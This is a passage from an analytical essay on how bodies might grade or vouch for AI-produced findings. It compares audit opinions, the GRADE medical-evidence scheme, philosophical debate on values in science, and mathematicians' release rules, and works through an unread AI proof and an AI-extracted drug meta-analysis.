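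The IAASB kept both levels in ISSA 5000, its 2024 standard for sustainability reports, which applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For limited assurance, the practitioner assesses the risk of misstatement for each disclosure, such as a company's total emissions. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner assesses that risk separately for different aspects of the disclosure, such as whether the total is complete and whether it is accurate.

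The drug case shows how little the negative wording can mean. Suppose that before any recheck there was an even chance that the AI system had garbled exactly one of the 12 trials, and otherwise it had garbled none. Three trials picked at random would miss a single garbled one 75% of the time. After a clean recheck, the chance that one of the 12 is garbled is therefore

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

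The chance has fallen by only seven points. The panel could truthfully say "Nothing has come to our attention", but it might not meet the auditors' minimum for limited assurance. To bring the chance below 5%, the panel would have to recheck all 12 trials, because 11 clean trials would still leave it at 7.7%.

Auditors avoid some of this work by concentrating on the items that could change the result. Suppose the system recorded that the drug halved deaths in a trial where it made no difference. If the trial carries 4% of the weight in the pooled estimate, correcting the error moves the estimate from 80 deaths per 1,000 patients to about 82. If it carries 40%, the estimate moves to about 106, above the 100 expected without the drug. (Both figures assume that the weights stay the same.) A panel that checked the three most heavily weighted trials would learn much more about the pooled result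 than one that checked three at random, and its report should give the combined weight of the trials it checked.

### Grading the parts of a clean report

A clean opinion does not distinguish accounts that are prudent throughout from accounts that only just pass. In 2012 the FRC changed its standards to require auditors of large British companies to describe the main risks of misstatement and how they responded. Tony Cates, then head of audit at KPMG in Britain, objected in *Audit reports* (2014) that shareholders still did not learn what the auditor found. He thought it pointless to call each estimate "acceptable", because a clean opinion already implies that. He wanted *graduated findings*, which show where in the acceptable range an estimate falls.

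KPMG tried this in its audit of the engine maker Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts. In its report, published in Rolls-Royce's *Annual report 2013*, KPMG gave an unmodified opinion and then described each main risk, its response and its findings. It found that the estimates for long-term engine service contracts led to "mildly cautious" profit recognition. It judged several other estimates "balanced", including those behind the value of development costs. KPMG called the estimate of what Rolls-Royce might have to pay if Daimler used its right to sell its half of a joint venture "acceptable but mildly optimistic", meaning that it thought the recorded liability somewhat low.

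KPMG also disclosed weaknesses in the controls over the service-contract estimates and said it had widened its tests in response. A standard clean opinion includes none of this. But KPMG gave no amounts for its findings, so a shareholder could not tell whether the caution about profit outweighed the optimism about the liability. KPMG added that its findings were not opinions on the individual risks, which limits how far a reader can hold it to the word "mildly".

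KPMG did not grade the risk from investigations into possible bribery on the scale. Prosecutors in Britain and the United States were conducting them, and KPMG accepted that it was too early to estimate any fine. In January 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £671 million to settle with the authorities, nearly eight times KPMG's £86 million materiality threshold for the 2013 accounts. The case shows that a careful report on the work done can leave a reader with little idea of how large the remaining risk is. It does not prove the 2013 report wrong, since the accounts disclosed the investigation and its outcome was unknown.

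Investors liked the trial, but few companies copied it. Collins and Cates (2014), in *Sharing audit insights*, reported that 80% of respondents to a KPMG survey wanted findings in audit reports, and offered to include them for any client. A company had to decide whether to accept before the final audit began, so that it could not wait to see whether the findings were flattering. KPMG could not require companies to accept, because an auditor's findings are confidential unless the client agrees to publish them.

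The FRC's *Extended auditor's reports* (2016) found that only 3 of the 153 first-year reports in its sample included findings, all from one KPMG partner. In the second year the number rose to 56 of 278, but 44 of these came from PwC. PwC put its results in the description of its tests because it did not want to give what it called "mini-opinions". KPMG included findings in only 5 of its 74 reports in the sample. Audit firms told the FRC that there was little demand for findings from the companies they audited, some of which saw publishing them as irreversible.

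Cates himself had worried that boards might give up their own judgement to stay close to the auditor's idea of the middle. Investors complained that words such as "significant" were too imprecise, and wanted the assumptions and ranges behind them. The FRC also cites research linking the longer reports to more share trading in companies that few analysts follow. This is weak evidence for the scale, because new reports from audit committees arrived at the same time and only a few audit reports contained graduated findings.

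*Independent Review into the Quality and Effectiveness of Audit* (Brydon, 2019), written for the British government, listed nine adopters of graduated findings as of August 2019 and recommended leaving the practice to the market. KPMG (2020) still listed graduated findings among its efforts to make audit reports more useful, and the FRC's *Snapshot 4*, a later review of 396 audit reports, again looked at their use. The practice thus survived as an option that companies could decline.

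Brydon wanted auditors to report graduated findings but opposed grading their overall opinion. Loan agreements often require an unmodified opinion, and a lender needs to know whether the borrower has one. Some people he consulted also feared that auditors would increasingly choose an easy middle grade to keep their clients, who can already shop around for a more favourable opinion. Endorsing bodies could likewise give one clear opinion on an AI finding as a whole and graded remarks on its parts.

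The British experience also suggests that such a body should be able to publish without the developer's permission. KPMG's deadline stopped companies from waiting for the findings before deciding whether to allow publication, but a company that expected bad findings could still decline to take part. An AI company with several hundred results could make that choice separately for each one.

### Who vouches for the finding first

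An auditor normally comments on someone else's statement. The directors prepare the accounts, take responsibility for them and confirm in writing that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. If they refuse to confirm this, the auditor must disclaim an opinion. Both sides follow accounting standards that set out what the accounts should look like. Assurance work on other subjects also has a party responsible for the subject and criteria that readers can consult. An AI finding may have neither, which is the main objection to using the auditor's opinion as a model.

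For a formal proof, most of the criteria already exist. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so two bodies that run the same file should get the same result. Experts must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but they can compare two definite statements. For the drug, handbooks on systematic reviews describe how to search for trials and extract their figures, so a panel can give an opinion on whether the AI system followed the method. That would not establish that the drug lowers deaths, because a review can follow every step and still reach a false conclusion if the trials were poor.

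The responsible party is harder to find. An AI system can't lose a licence or be sued for withholding information. The company that ran it can, but OpenAI released its manuscripts only as raw research data, which is a much weaker commitment than directors make when they approve accounts. A mathematician could take responsibility for a manuscript, but would have to understand it first, and then the body would no longer be dealing with an unread proof.

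A developer could more easily vouch for the model's record, including failed attempts and discarded proofs, and an auditor could check that statement against the developer's logs. A developer that refused access to the logs would be acting like managers who block an audit, and the body should decline to give an opinion on the model's record.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for such inspections. Its AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, which covers time-limited audits of particular systems, to AAL-4, which is continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels apply to audits of companies' safety and security claims and practices, and the paper does not offer them as grades for scientific findings. A level describes how thoroughly the auditor examined a company, so a company audited at a high level may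 still have done badly.

Grading access would be useful for findings too. A body could report that it found no error whether it had only the manuscript, had also seen the model's logs, or could run the model again on similar problems. Readers should know which level of access it had, particularly when the model is unreleased and they cannot try it themselves.

### The opinions in the two invented cases

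For the unread proof, an auditor would find no misstatement but a pervasive lack of evidence, and the body would write:

> We do not express an opinion on whether this work proves the conjecture, because we lack sufficient evidence. No mathematician has read the whole manuscript, and we have not established that the formal statement expresses the conjecture.

On its own, this would treat the manuscript like one with no Lean file at all. The ban on clean opinions about parts keeps the body from adding "but the formal proof is sound" to the same report. It can issue a separate report on agreed-upon procedures, which contains no opinion:

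> We ran the Lean file that came with the manuscript, and Lean accepted it. We attach Lean's list of every assumption the final theorem depends on.

Once a mathematician confirms that the formal statement expresses the conjecture and that the assumptions are standard, the body can replace its disclaimer with an unmodified opinion that the conjecture has a formal proof. In an other-matter paragraph, it would tell readers that no one has read the whole manuscript and that the opinion doesn't cover its argument. Under the auditor's scheme, a fairly small piece of work therefore moves the body from no opinion to an unmodified one, with no intermediate grade for a proof that is probably right.

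For the drug, the body would first narrow the subject to something with criteria, namely whether the pooled estimate follows from the trial reports by the stated method. The nine trials that it has not rechecked all feed into the estimate. If they carry much of the weight, their possible effects are pervasive, and the panel should disclaim an opinion. If the three rechecked trials carry, say, 85% of the weight, and the panel has also checked the search and the calculation, it could give a qualified opinion:

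> In our opinion, the estimate of a 20% fall in deaths follows from the published trial reports by the stated method, except for the possible effects of errors in the nine trials we did not recheck. We express no opinion on the quality of the trials or on whether doctors should prescribe the drug.

The 85% figure makes the qualification reasonable only if errors in the nine small trials would not add up. An AI system that misreads one kind of table may misread it in all nine trials, always in the same direction. The panel should therefore recheck at least one trial of each reporting format before signing, even one too small to matter alone.

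## Grading the evidence apart from the recommendation, as guideline panels do

The auditor's opinion on the drug doesn't cover whether the trials were any good or whether to prescribe it, and a doctor needs to know both. Panels that write medical guidelines address these questions in separate steps, usually using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 90 organizations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), have adopted GRADE, according to *Developing WHO guidelines*.

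For each outcome, such as deaths or bleeding, a panel rates the *certainty of evidence*, meaning how sure it is that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. If it lowers the rating, it must pick its reason from a list of five. A doctor who reads that the certainty is only moderate because the interval is too wide can check the interval and disagree, which is much harder to do with a bare "medium". The panel decides separately what to advise, so it doesn't have to inflate the rating to justify firm advice. *Credible knowledge*, a pilot study of a modified GRADE for autism treatments, calls this separation a defining feature of the method.

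### How a panel reaches a rating

In 2025 GRADE's developers published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven *BMJ* papers. The panel first specifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome it is asking about. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, while evidence from other studies starts at low certainty because patients who get a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment fails to remove. The panel then looks for reasons to lower the rating.

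| Reason to rate down | What the panel worries about |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies may have distorted the results |
| Inconsistency | The studies disagree and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question |
| Imprecision | The interval is so wide that the true effect may lie on the other side of the threshold |
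| Publication bias | Researchers or companies may have kept unfavourable results to themselves |

Imprecision has the clearest rules. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets a panel choose as its threshold either zero effect or the *minimal important difference*, the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the 95% interval crosses the chosen threshold, the panel lowers its rating. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. A panel that asks only whether the drugs save any lives keeps its rating, since the interval excludes zero. If it asks whether they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, it must lower the rating, but with a threshold of 5 it need not.

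A wider confidence interval can lower the certainty rating by two levels. In a comparison of steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the lower dose prevented 21 deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 deaths prevented to 36 extra deaths. Because that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, the certainty falls to low even if the trials have no other fault.

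If a treatment seems to cut a risk by more than about 30 or 40%, the panel should also consider rating down the evidence for small numbers, even when the confidence interval does not cross the threshold, because later trials often fail to repeat such effects. The panel works out how many patients a single trial would need to detect a modest effect, and rates down if all the trials together have fewer. For example, a trial would need roughly 4,000 patients to detect a one-quarter reduction in a 10% death rate.

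For risk of bias, the panel sorts the studies into low and high risk and checks how much weight each group carries in the pooled result. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Core GRADE 4* rating down if high-risk studies carry more than about 55 to 65% of the weight. Otherwise, the panel compares the two groups' results. In one review of steroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that steroids shortened hospital stays by 1 day, and the high-risk trials found 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not rate down. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers could have pooled all the trials without rating down, because agreement suggests that the flaws had little effect on the results.

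Grading the evidence takes judgment. One team of reviewers counted a trial as high-risk if it failed a single item on the checklist, while another team, reviewing observational studies, required three failures out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two failures reasonable and a higher one questionable, but they concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias. If a team reports its threshold, readers can at least see how it classified the studies.

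Publication bias is harder to judge, since the panel has to guess at studies it can't see. Guyatt and colleagues cite a comparison of 74 antidepressant trials with the US drug regulator's own files. The regulator had judged 38 positive, and researchers published 37 of them. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared as positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 favourable trials out of 51. Panels usually don't have the regulator's files, so they look for warning signs, such as a set of small trials that all had industry funding, and record the bias as "undetected" or "strongly suspected". Anyone grading results that an AI company has selected for release has much the same problem.

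Indirectness concerns how well the evidence fits the question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes trials from 2020 and 2021 in which antibody treatments lowered deaths from covid-19. Then the omicron variant spread, and the antibodies neutralized it much less well in the laboratory. The trials were still sound, but their patients had been infected with earlier variants. A WHO panel concluded that the trials now gave only very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the antibodies. A panel can check for inconsistency between young and old patients by comparing trial results from both groups, but if the trials included only the young, it faces indirectness and has to reason about whether the old would respond in the same way.

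A panel can also move a rating up, mainly for well-run observational studies. It may add one level if a treatment or habit at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which is enough to add one level. A steady rise in the effect with the dose can also earn a level, but another factor can produce the same pattern. In several studies, people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer because they also smoked more. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* explains that the fuller version of GRADE also lets a panel rate up when the likely remaining distortions would have worked against the result.

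Panels that need one rating for the whole body of evidence usually take the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. Each level has matching plain wording:

| Certainty | Wording for a benefit |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment lowers deaths |
| Moderate | The treatment likely lowers deaths |
| Low | The treatment may lower deaths |
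| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the treatment lowers deaths |

In GRADE, "likely" has no percentage attached, unlike in the IPCC's and EFSA's scales. A reader who applies the IPCC's 66% to a GRADE table is adding a number that the panel never gave.

### From certainty to advice

A panel makes a strong recommendation if the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks, and a conditional one if the balance is less clear. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) lists the main considerations for an individual patient as benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of evidence, and what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity matter most when the panel advises a whole population. A strong recommendation generally requires high or moderate certainty.

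Suppose a panel has moderate certainty that a drug lowers deaths. If the drug is cheap and has few side effects, nearly every patient would want it, and a strong recommendation makes sense. If it leaves one patient in ten with permanent nerve damage, some would refuse it, and the panel should make a conditional recommendation even though the evidence about deaths is the same.

Panels often break the rule about certainty. A strong recommendation based on low or very low certainty evidence is called *discordant*. Paul Alexander and colleagues found in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) and *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* that discordant recommendations were frequent in WHO's guidelines and often inconsistent with GRADE's guidance. National guidelines contain them too. *Strong recommendations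 from low certainty evidence*, an analysis of 202 recommendations in eight national guidelines, found that almost three quarters were strong and that 64% of the strong ones were discordant, which means nearly half of all the recommendations were discordant.

GRADE's developers generally discourage strong recommendations when confidence in the evidence is low, but they accept some. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for a guideline-writing platform, describes five situations that may justify one. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. One is a deadly disease with no good alternative. MAGICapp notes that WHO strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for avian influenza, although the evidence came from seasonal influenza. In another, a treatment's benefit is doubtful and its harm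 or cost is well established, so the panel strongly recommends against it. In a third, weak evidence suggests that two treatments work equally well, and good evidence shows that one does less harm.

Most of the discordant recommendations in the eight national guidelines fitted one of the five situations, but no panel said so in its guideline. Outside analysts matched them afterwards, which is weak evidence that the panels had reasoned that way. When Alexander (2015) and his team interviewed members of WHO panels for his doctoral research, the reasons members gave included doubts about the value of conditional recommendations, political considerations, and high confidence in the benefits despite a formal rating of low.

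Anyone who wants to copy the scheme should worry that panel members may believe more than their grade allows. If they do, either the grade leaves out something they know or they are overconfident, and readers can't tell which. Panels also have an incentive to overstate, since WHO's strong recommendations are adopted more often than its conditional ones. GRADE can't prevent any of this, but because it records certainty and advice separately, outsiders could at least count the mismatches. An endorsing body could also require its members, whenever they give strong advice on a weak finding, to name the exception that justifies it.

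The separation is also incomplete. In the pneumonia example, the certainty depends on how many deaths the panel considers important, which is a value judgement. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer the zero threshold to reviewers who would rather leave such judgements to others.

### Evidence that comes out of a model

Panels sometimes need a figure that nobody has observed, such as how many more breast cancer deaths yearly mammograms would prevent over several decades than mammograms every two years, so they take it from a model. How GRADE treats such figures is the closest it comes to a rule for an AI system's prediction.

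*GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, 2021) presents an approach based on expert consultations and an international workshop. According to its abstract, the participants agreed that GRADE's existing reasons for doubting evidence also apply to the outputs of models. When the paper appeared, GRADE's developers and modellers were still working out detailed rules for each reason, so later teams had to fill in much of the method themselves.

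*Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* examined modelled estimates of how many people have back pain, neck pain and knee arthritis. Its authors judged risk of bias by the credibility of the model, including its structure and calibration, and by the certainty of the evidence for each input. Then they considered indirectness. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* started more simply, by setting the initial certainty at that of the least certain main input. It then used a questionnaire on the model's credibility and relevance to judge bias and indirectness.

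A panel could apply both ideas to an AI prediction. Suppose a system that has learned from adult trials predicts that the drug would lower deaths among children by 15%, and nobody has run a trial in children. The panel starts from its certainty in the adult evidence, which is moderate. It takes off one level because nobody has compared the system's earlier predictions with real trials. If there is reason to think children respond differently, it takes off another and arrives at very low. The developer could address the first deduction by testing the system on trials it hasn't seen, and the second with a small study in children.

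Starting from the weakest input can overstate the certainty of the output. If a model needs five independent inputs and each has a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time. Some inputs barely affect the output, though, so a panel should vary each one and see how much the output changes. This is routine for a disease model, but with a large language model the panel usually can't even list the inputs, because the developer trained it on an enormous body of text and has not published the details. The certainty of the inputs is then unknown, and the panel has to rely much more on how accurate the model's past outputs were.

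### How well AI systems summarize evidence

In the invented drug case, the AI system summarizes existing trials and predicts nothing new. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested a related task in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions?* They took 9,107 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence, and turned each review's objectives into a question. They then compared eight AI systems' answers with the reviews' own conclusions, which normally state both what the review found and how certain the evidence is.

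To keep AI systems from doing well by simply finding the Cochrane review online, the researchers filtered their web access to remove Cochrane pages and anything published after the review. They then split each answer into single facts and gave it two scores. *Precision* is the share of the answer's facts that the review supports, reduced if the review contradicts any of them. *Recall* is the share of the facts in the Cochrane conclusion that the answer covers. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two and runs from 0 to 1.

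The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. This sounds worse than it is. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three. Its precision is

0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54.

If the answer also covers two of the five facts in the Cochrane conclusion, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.46. An answer with a single contradicted fact can therefore score below 0.5, and a true statement that is not in the review lowers the score. The winning system also belongs to an older generation of OpenAI models, so current systems can probably do better.

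Jung and colleagues also tested products that people already use for medical questions, including Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence, without hiding the Cochrane reviews. The products scored between 0.361 and 0.522, and some of their conclusions contradicted the available review.

The researchers used a language model, gpt-5.4-mini, for marking and compared its marks with those of two doctors on samples of 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall.

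| | Two doctors agreed | Model and doctor agreed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Precision labels | 69% | 70% |
| Recall labels | 83% | 85% |

The model agreed with each doctor about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. That is a good result for the model, but it is sobering that two physicians with the review in front of them disagreed on nearly a third of the precision labels. The result also doesn't show that the model could assign GRADE ratings. Deciding whether a text supports a sentence is much narrower than deciding whether the faults of 12 trials together justify lowering a rating by one level, so a panel would need to test the model's ratings separately.

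The scores also don't measure how often an AI system miscopies a figure. A system might extract every number correctly and then write a poor summary, or miscopy numbers and write a good one. The drug panel rechecked only three trials, but that recheck is better evidence of how accurately the system copies figures.

### The drug, domain by domain

A panel would need a few more details to grade the invented case. Suppose all 12 trials were randomized and enrolled the kind of patient the panel has in mind, and the well-run ones carry 70% of the weight. The panel considers 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients important. The estimate is 20 fewer, with an interval from 5 to 33.

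| Step | What the panel sees | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Randomized trials | High |
| Risk of bias | The weaker trials agree with the well-run ones | None |
| Inconsistency | Effects are similar across trials | None |
| Indirectness | Patients match, and the trials counted deaths rather than a laboratory marker | None |
| Imprecision | The interval excludes zero but includes effects smaller than 10 | None for "lowers deaths"; one level for "lowers deaths by an important amount" |
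| Publication bias | Several large trials, various funders, no visible gap in the results | None |

The panel would have high certainty that the drug lowers deaths and moderate certainty that the reduction is important. But nothing in the table has required the panel to mention that an AI system extracted all the figures and that nobody has rechecked those from nine of the trials. The scheme's five reasons concern the studies, and panels using it assume that the reviewers copied the figures correctly. If the same AI system also judged which trials were well run, the other rows are in doubt too.

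The panel could take off a level for "risk of bias", but readers would then blame the trials. Treating the AI system as a model and questioning its credibility, following Brozek and colleagues, fits better. The clearest solution is to add a sixth reason for lowering a rating, such as "unchecked extraction". This would lower the two ratings to moderate and low, so the panel would write that the drug likely lowers deaths and may lower them by an important amount. A critic who thinks the deduction is unfair can settle the matter by rechecking the other nine trials, which is far less work than running a new one.

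The panel's choice of threshold affects its advice. If the panel grades the claim that the drug lowers deaths at all, its certainty is moderate, and it may strongly recommend the drug if it is cheap and safe. If it grades the claim that the reduction is important, its certainty is low, and the recommendation should normally be conditional. Core GRADE has panels choose the threshold before they calculate the effect. A body that grades AI findings should publish its threshold in advance, or people will suspect that it picked the threshold to suit the advice.

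### Why the scheme fits a proof badly

Most of the table would be empty for the unread proof. Imprecision doesn't apply, because a theorem has no confidence interval. Two sound trials can find different reductions, such as 15% and 25%, but a theorem can't have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample. A company's unpublished failed attempts are evidence about its model's general reliability, but they don't make a valid proof any less valid. A theorem also doesn't get a higher rating for being spectacular.

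A body could perhaps replace GRADE's starting levels with its own for proofs: high if Lean accepts the proof and a specialist has compared the formal and informal statements, moderate if referees have read it, and low if neither has happened. GRADE's levels reflect long experience of how randomized and observational studies mislead people. Until the body has figures on how often AI-written proofs in each group turn out to be wrong, its levels will be little more than guesses.

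A deeper problem is that GRADE weighs the evidence as a whole, so good trials with 70% of the weight can make up for bad ones with 30%. But a single broken step invalidates a proof, which is also why the auditors' qualified opinion suits proofs badly. If each unchecked step independently has a 1% chance of a fatal error, a proof with one unchecked step is 99% likely to hold, and a proof with 100 of them is only 37% likely to hold.

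GRADE's indirectness criterion does carry over almost unchanged, because any gap between the Lean statement and the conjecture is a mismatch between the evidence and the question. GRADE's practice of rating each outcome separately is also useful, because it lets the body rate the formal statement high and the manuscript's argument very low. The body shouldn't then use the lowest rating as the overall one, because that would hide what Lean has established.

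The body can also separate its advice from its grade. It might write that it is very uncertain whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture, and strongly recommend that a specialist compare the two before anyone builds on the result. This would be a discordant recommendation, but it would pass GRADE's test of low regret because the specialist would lose only a few hours or days if the statements matched.

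## Whether a body should grade at all

IPCC authors, auditors and guideline panels disagree about what a grade should describe, but they all assume that a body may grade findings. Some philosophers doubt that a body can grade on scientific grounds alone, because the choice of grade depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Many mathematicians worry instead that someone will vouch for an AI proof that no human understands.

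### Grades and the cost of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the first objection in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a sensible person would demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

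Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let each user decide what to do. A scientist couldn't judge how bad an error would be for every user, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. Mistaking a contaminated batch of polio vaccine for a safe one is much worse if the vaccine goes to children than if it goes to animals.

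Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7. Jeffrey answered that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. This distinction is plausible for one person's private belief, but a panel has to settle on something to publish.

Katie Steele argued in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) that even if scientists can hold beliefs without weighing the consequences of error, advisers have to express those beliefs on a scale that policymakers can use. The beliefs often don't fit the scale's categories, so the adviser has to choose which category to use, and each choice may mislead in a different direction.

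Suppose a panel puts the probability that a drug lowers deaths at 0.62 to 0.72. The IPCC's "likely" starts at 0.66, inside that range, so the panel may overstate its case if it uses that term. It could instead write "more likely than not", which starts at 0.5 and is correct across the whole range, but this may leave out some of what the panel knows.

If every figure in the range is equally plausible, "likely" has a 60% chance of being right, since 0.06 of the range's 0.10 lies above the threshold. A panel that minds both errors equally should therefore write "likely". If it considers overstatement twice as bad as understatement, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for "likely" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the weaker term, so it should write the weaker term. The weaker term becomes the better choice once overstatement is more than 1.5 times as bad, and clinical trials can't establish whether it is.

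Going back to yes-or-no decisions would make this problem worse. "Accept" and "reject" form the coarsest scale, so more beliefs fit it badly and the mistakes are larger.

Gregor Betz defended the older ideal of value-free advice in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge a statement until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range or saying only that an outcome is possible. A sufficiently hedged statement may be as safe as the everyday facts that people rely on without considering the consequences of a mistake. The drug panel could write "62–72%" or, if it has to use a standard term, "more likely than not".

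Steele's argument still applies to the second option. A panel that always picks the safer wording is treating overstatement as the worse error, and if the drug is cheap and the disease deadly, its caution may harm patients. The numerical range is better because it leaves the decision to the doctor. But the panel still has to decide how wide to make it, and a wider range, such as 0.55 to 0.80, would have been safer.

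Betz's defence therefore works best for statements that carry almost no doubt, such as "Lean accepts the file" or "we rechecked three of the 12 trials". It works tolerably for ranges and badly for a short scale of words. A body that wants such a scale can publish the range next to the word. It can also decide publicly, before it sees any company's findings, how to treat a belief that straddles the boundary between two words. That decision would still involve a value judgement, but the body would make it only once.

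### Endorsing only what somebody understands

A mathematician could accept all of this and still refuse to grade an unread proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a group of mathematicians issued on 2 June 2026 and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, describes what such a person wants to protect. A proof should make its conclusion certain and also show why it is true. Results should have specific authors who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness. Nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow an argument.

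The declaration also warns that AI systems can write plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and extends this warning to formalisations.

In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author of the declaration, describes expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics. Similarly, in an open letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, twenty-five leading mathematicians called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and feared that mass production of true-or-false statements could destroy fertile ground. On this view, a body that grades a proof "very probably correct" rewards solving problems rather than understanding, and encourages companies to produce more such proofs without giving anyone a reason to explain them.

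The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has turned this view into practical rules. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI says its members came together in September 2026 after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. They surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and published their recommendations on 29 September.

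AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For results that companies produce anyway, it recommends two tracks. On one track, a mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it follows the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks.

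If nobody understands the paper yet, the company should also search the literature for earlier work, produce a readable version, and deposit the paper in a repository that no AI company controls. It should name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. It should formalise the proof as far as possible. If full formalisation would take too long, it should state which parts are formal, for example everything except standard results that mathematicians accept. A company that releases many results at once should also report how many comparable problems its models failed to solve.

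AGMAI also wants companies to pay for efforts to understand the results. Existing nonprofit institutions would choose which efforts to fund, so that neither the company nor AGMAI directs the research.

Stating a proof's formalisation status is a modest form of grading, so AGMAI's rules allow a good deal of public information about a proof that nobody understands. The rules reserve traditional endorsement, in which a mathematician signs the paper and answers questions about it, for proofs that someone understands.

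This is a sound rule for a journal, which exists partly to spread understanding, but other readers may need an answer sooner. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved a hypothesis about how hard certain problems are for computers. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, told AFP in an interview published by The Standard that the result doesn't threaten security, but that extensions of it might require stronger encryption. An agency that sets encryption standards would want to know how likely the result is to be true, even if nobody understands the proof for years. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer, because people share the thinking behind a solution, which he considers often more valuable than the solution.

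Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, propose a way to serve both kinds of reader. They argue that publication has always certified both that the knowledge is valid and that a human made it. Under their scheme, reviewers would first judge a paper's quality as they do now, regardless of who or what produced it. They would then grade the human contribution by asking what the best AI research system of the day could have produced.

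| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| A | An AI system could have produced the work |
| B | The work needed human direction at identifiable stages |
| C | The work began with a formulation beyond the reach of current AI systems |

Journals would reserve slots for papers openly produced by AI, and reviewers would use these as a benchmark for the grades. The scheme sensibly doesn't rely on authors to disclose AI use. Lu and colleagues cite a study of more than 75,000 papers in which about 0.1% disclosed it, although 70% of journals had adopted policies requiring disclosure.

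They also distinguish several levels of personal responsibility. An "idea-originator" supplies only the formulation, an "endorser" has reviewed the output and accepts responsibility for its quality, and a "full author" has verified all the content. Naming an endorser would give readers the accountable person the Leiden Declaration asks for, without implying that this person discovered the result.

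In Lu and colleagues' scheme, the letters A, B and C grade the human contribution, so a C paper can be just as reliable as an A paper, which readers may not expect. The quality layer still requires reviewers who can follow the work, and an unread proof has none. Lu and colleagues have tried the scheme only by working through two sample submissions.

### What the invited experts agreed to say

Experts can lend a result credibility without endorsing it. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* said AGMAI would help guide the "review and communication" of AI results. AGMAI says it advises companies on matters such as how to present and release results, and has no decision-making power at any of them. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, added that members take no money from AI companies and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have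 signed nothing that limits their public statements.

According to Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية*, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, AGMAI left it to mathematicians at large to judge how well the company had followed AGMAI's recommendations. The article also reports that only ten of 719 manuscripts included the model's chain of thought. That count may be unreliable, because the article seems to reverse the repository's figure for formalised proofs.

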